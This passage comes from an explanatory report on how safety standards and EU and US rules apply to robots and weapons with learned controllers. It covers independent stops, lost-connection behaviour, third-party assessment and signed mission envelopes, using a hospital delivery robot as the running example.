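Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about 3 million hours without a failure. One robot would need 600 years and the fleet of 1,000 about seven months, and the count might have to start again after retraining. The 240 collision-free runs in Huang and colleagues' arm experiments would add up to four hours if each lasted a minute.

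Designers therefore do not give the learned controller a safety grade. They assume that it may command anything its output format allows, and use simpler parts that they can analyse for the protective function. But a poor controller still makes accidents more likely. If it drove at people so often that the robot needed its protective function once an hour, more than 90% of the function's failures would coincide with a need for it, instead of 7%.

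ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, classifies systems partly by this kind of influence. It distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, AI that is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, and AI that is separated from the function well enough to have no effect on it. The delivery robot's learned controller probably belongs in the third group, because it influences how often the robot needs protection.

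The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for the first. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. One architecture the report discusses uses a conventional supervisor to keep an AI system within safe limits, which is essentially the interlock described here.

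TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them but was still a draft in 2025, so a manufacturer should check its status before relying on it.

### Industrial robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers its installation with tools, fences and other machines. The standard requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger. Both must work whatever the robot's program commands. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the robot.

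The standard also covers limits on the robot's speed and the space it may move in. A designer can rely on a software limit for protection only if that limit meets the required safety grade, so a number in the learned controller's settings doesn't count. The 2025 edition specifies the required reliability for each function and has lighter requirements for a class of small, slow robots. It adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect safety.

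ISO 10218 has long had a narrow rule on lost connections. If a wireless teach pendant, the hand-held unit for programming a robot, loses contact in manual mode, the robot must stop. Restoring the connection must not restart the robot.

A hospital delivery robot is a service robot, so the standard does not cover it. Its supplier would have to look at standards for service robots or driverless trucks, but neither kind is written for a learned controller on an edge server.

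ISO 10218 also fits two-legged robots poorly, because cutting the power can make them fall. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. Part 1 covers the robot itself and is due in 2028. Until then, makers have to define a safe stop themselves and persuade an assessor that their definition is right.

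### What a certificate covers

A safety controller's certificate covers only the controller, in the configurations that the assessor examined. If the hospital connects it to an ungraded scanner, the braking function as a whole has no grade. If a technician sets the scanner's warning zone to 0.3 m when the robot needs 0.6 m to stop, the robot can hit someone even if every part works perfectly.

The supplier therefore has to provide evidence for the complete function, including the required level, the failure-rate calculation, the response time, the safety settings and tests with deliberately introduced faults. For a function that depends on messages, such as a remote stop, the calculation has to include the network. Designers normally limit undetected communication errors to 1% of the permitted failure rate, which is 10⁻⁸ an hour at the highest failure rate allowed for level d.

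Tests and calculations complement each other, as shown by the walking robot that Ding and colleagues disconnected twelve times. Twelve successful stops are good evidence that the design responds correctly to the four kinds of broken link they tried. They give almost no information about whether the failure rate is as low as one in a million hours, which has to be calculated from component data and an analysis of the circuit. But a calculation alone could miss that the robot loses its balance while stopping.

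### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are usually voluntary, but a law can make it useful to follow them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets mandatory safety requirements for machines sold or first used in the EU. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the corrected legal text, though Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) gives 14 January. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027 may remain on sale.

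The regulation excludes weapons, aircraft and most road vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to a military drone or a robotaxi. The delivery robot fits the regulation's definition of autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement.

Several of its requirements correspond closely to parts of an interlock.

| Subject | Requirement | On the delivery robot |
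|---|---|---|
| Control errors | faults in hardware or logic must not create a hazard | a wrong command from the model must not injure anyone |
| Safety limits | neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard | an envelope may narrow the machine limits, but a dangerous increase is illegal |
| Corruption | critical software and data need adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions | the robot protects its stored speed limits and records changes |
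| Wireless control | a failed or faulty connection must not create a hazard | a frozen server must not leave the robot driving blindly |
| Network failure | neither an interruption nor the return of the connection may create a hazard | old commands must not set the robot moving |
| Held objects | nothing that the machine holds may fall or fly off | a gripper must keep its load when the power fails |

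These requirements mostly specify results. The law doesn't prescribe a watchdog, a separate safety controller or a digital signature, so a manufacturer may use other means that work. This leaves room for better designs, but a buyer can't infer from a robot's legal approval that it contains an independent interlock.

The rules on stopping are more specific, but not all of them cover the delivery robot's travel. Most machines need an emergency stop, but the section that requires it doesn't apply to a mobile machine's travel. For travel, a driver must be able to brake and, where safety requires it, must also have an emergency device with a fully independent control. The delivery robot has no driver, so it comes under general rules instead. Nothing may impede a stop, and the robot must brake safely under all permitted loads and ground conditions. It must also either work in a protected enclosure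 or detect people and obstacles, and only detection is practical in a hospital corridor.

### Does a lost link have to stop the robot?

European Union law effectively requires a watchdog on remote-controlled machines. The machine must stop automatically and immediately if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The law lets the manufacturer choose the time limit. It also requires these machines to respond only to their intended control units, which is hard to guarantee on a shared network without authentication.

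This watchdog rule applies to machines that a person drives remotely. An autonomous robot instead has a supervisor, who receives information and alerts through a supervisory function and may use it only to stop or start the robot or send it to a safe position. Where an autonomous machine needs this function, it must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

It is unclear whether the regulation allows a disconnected robot to keep moving. On a strict reading, a lost link makes the supervisory function inactive, so the delivery robot would have to stop at once, even in a fire doorway. But the regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance", which suggests that short gaps are acceptable. It also requires that the robot perform its safety functions by itself and that a network failure not create a hazard. A short, slow drive to an approved bay seems consistent with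 those aims. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with an assessor before relying on a 60-second lease.

The law is clearer on restarting. A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this doesn't create a hazard, so the hospital could let the robot resume after ten seconds of stable contact and a fresh set of checks.

### Machines that learn

The regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act outside a "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a mission envelope. However, the manufacturer could define one space for the robot's whole life, because it doesn't require a new space for each delivery or require anyone to approve it.

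These machines must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. A separate rule requires all control systems to have a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions. Both records are kept only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a justified request. These provisions give a nurse injured by the robot no right to see them.

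Machine learning also affects who assesses the product. Third-party assessment is compulsory for safety components and built-in systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that other listed categories need outside assessment only if the manufacturer hasn't fully applied harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for this purpose. Conventional logic units for safety functions are among these other categories. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to write the interlock as ordinary software.

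It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that is trained once and then frozen. The law firm reads the category broadly and expects compulsory assessment for any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. A cautious manufacturer would assume the same. Replacing the model later could also count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer hadn't planned for the change and it created a new hazard that required additional protection.

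### What the AI omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It left the Machinery Regulation's start date unchanged, but machinery no longer comes directly under the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

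The change was meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes it as a reorganisation of the obligations, but notes that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves workers in a two-year gap. Its example is a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The Machinery Regulation does lack detailed rules on training data, quality management and similar matters. But the gap is narrower than the example suggests, because from January 2027 the regulation will require protection against control errors and, for self-evolving systems, decision records and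 outside assessment. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products until August 2028, so keeping machinery under that act might not have brought those protections sooner.

The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. According to its explanatory text, a function qualifies only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation or convenience alone is not enough. A learned controller that only drives the delivery robot may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while a learned person detector that triggers the brakes is much more likely to fall under them. This again favours keeping protection separate from driving, but it also gives providers a reason to describe a safety-critical model as a convenience feature.

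### Weapons that lose contact

US policy on autonomous weapons once had an explicit rule for lost connections. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) distinguished autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact or its communications degraded, it was not allowed to choose new targets by itself, but it could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

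The rule also appears in an amended version of the Department of Defense directive, but not in the version that replaced it in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure, along with jamming, software errors and other problems. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this list repeats the one from 2012. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the definition says this doesn't mean reducing the risk as far as possible by never attacking.

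Deleting the rule probably changed less in practice than it appears. Under the old directive, a weapon that broke the rule couldn't go through routine approval and needed approval from senior officials. Under the new one, a weapon that is semi-autonomous while connected but selects its own targets when disconnected has an autonomous mode, so it also needs senior approval unless it belongs to an exempt group, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. However, readers now have to derive the safe default from the definitions, because the new directive no longer states it explicitly.

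The 2023 version is stricter in another respect. The 2012 directive required weapons to complete an attack within the time that commanders and operators intended, or else to end it or ask the operator. The new one adds the intended geographic area and other relevant limits. A mission envelope typically contains such limits, but the directive doesn't require a digital signature on them or a separate device to enforce them.

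Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the 2023 version the first major update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*). The version history in GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists nothing after January 2023, so a later revision seems unlikely, though catalogues can lag behind official changes.

### Which rules require an interlock?

The table compares what each text requires. "Independent stop" here means a stop that works even if the ordinary controller is wrong.

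| Text | Independent stop | Safe behaviour on lost connection | Signed mission envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | no, but it grades one if the machine needs it | no general rule | no |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | no, guidance only | no, guidance only | no |
| ISO 10218:2025 | yes | for wireless hand-held controls | no |
| ISO 25785-1 | not yet published | not yet published | not yet published |
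| EU Machinery Regulation | requires safe stopping, but not a separate mechanism in every case | yes | no |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | no | yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles | no |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | no | no specific rule | no, but it requires limits on time and area |

None of the published texts requires a signed mission envelope. The Machinery Regulation's rule on protection against corruption gives manufacturers a good reason to sign safety-critical limits, but they could protect those limits in other ways. India's drone permissions came closer. A drone needed a signed file before take-off, but the tests only required it to record violations after take-off.

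Safety law also does little to ensure that a robot is on the right errand. A robot that drives safely to the wrong room may comply fully with the Machinery Regulation, as long as it stays inside the space its manufacturer defined. A hospital that wants the robot to refuse such a trip has to require the signed envelope in its purchase contract and test the envelope before accepting the robot.
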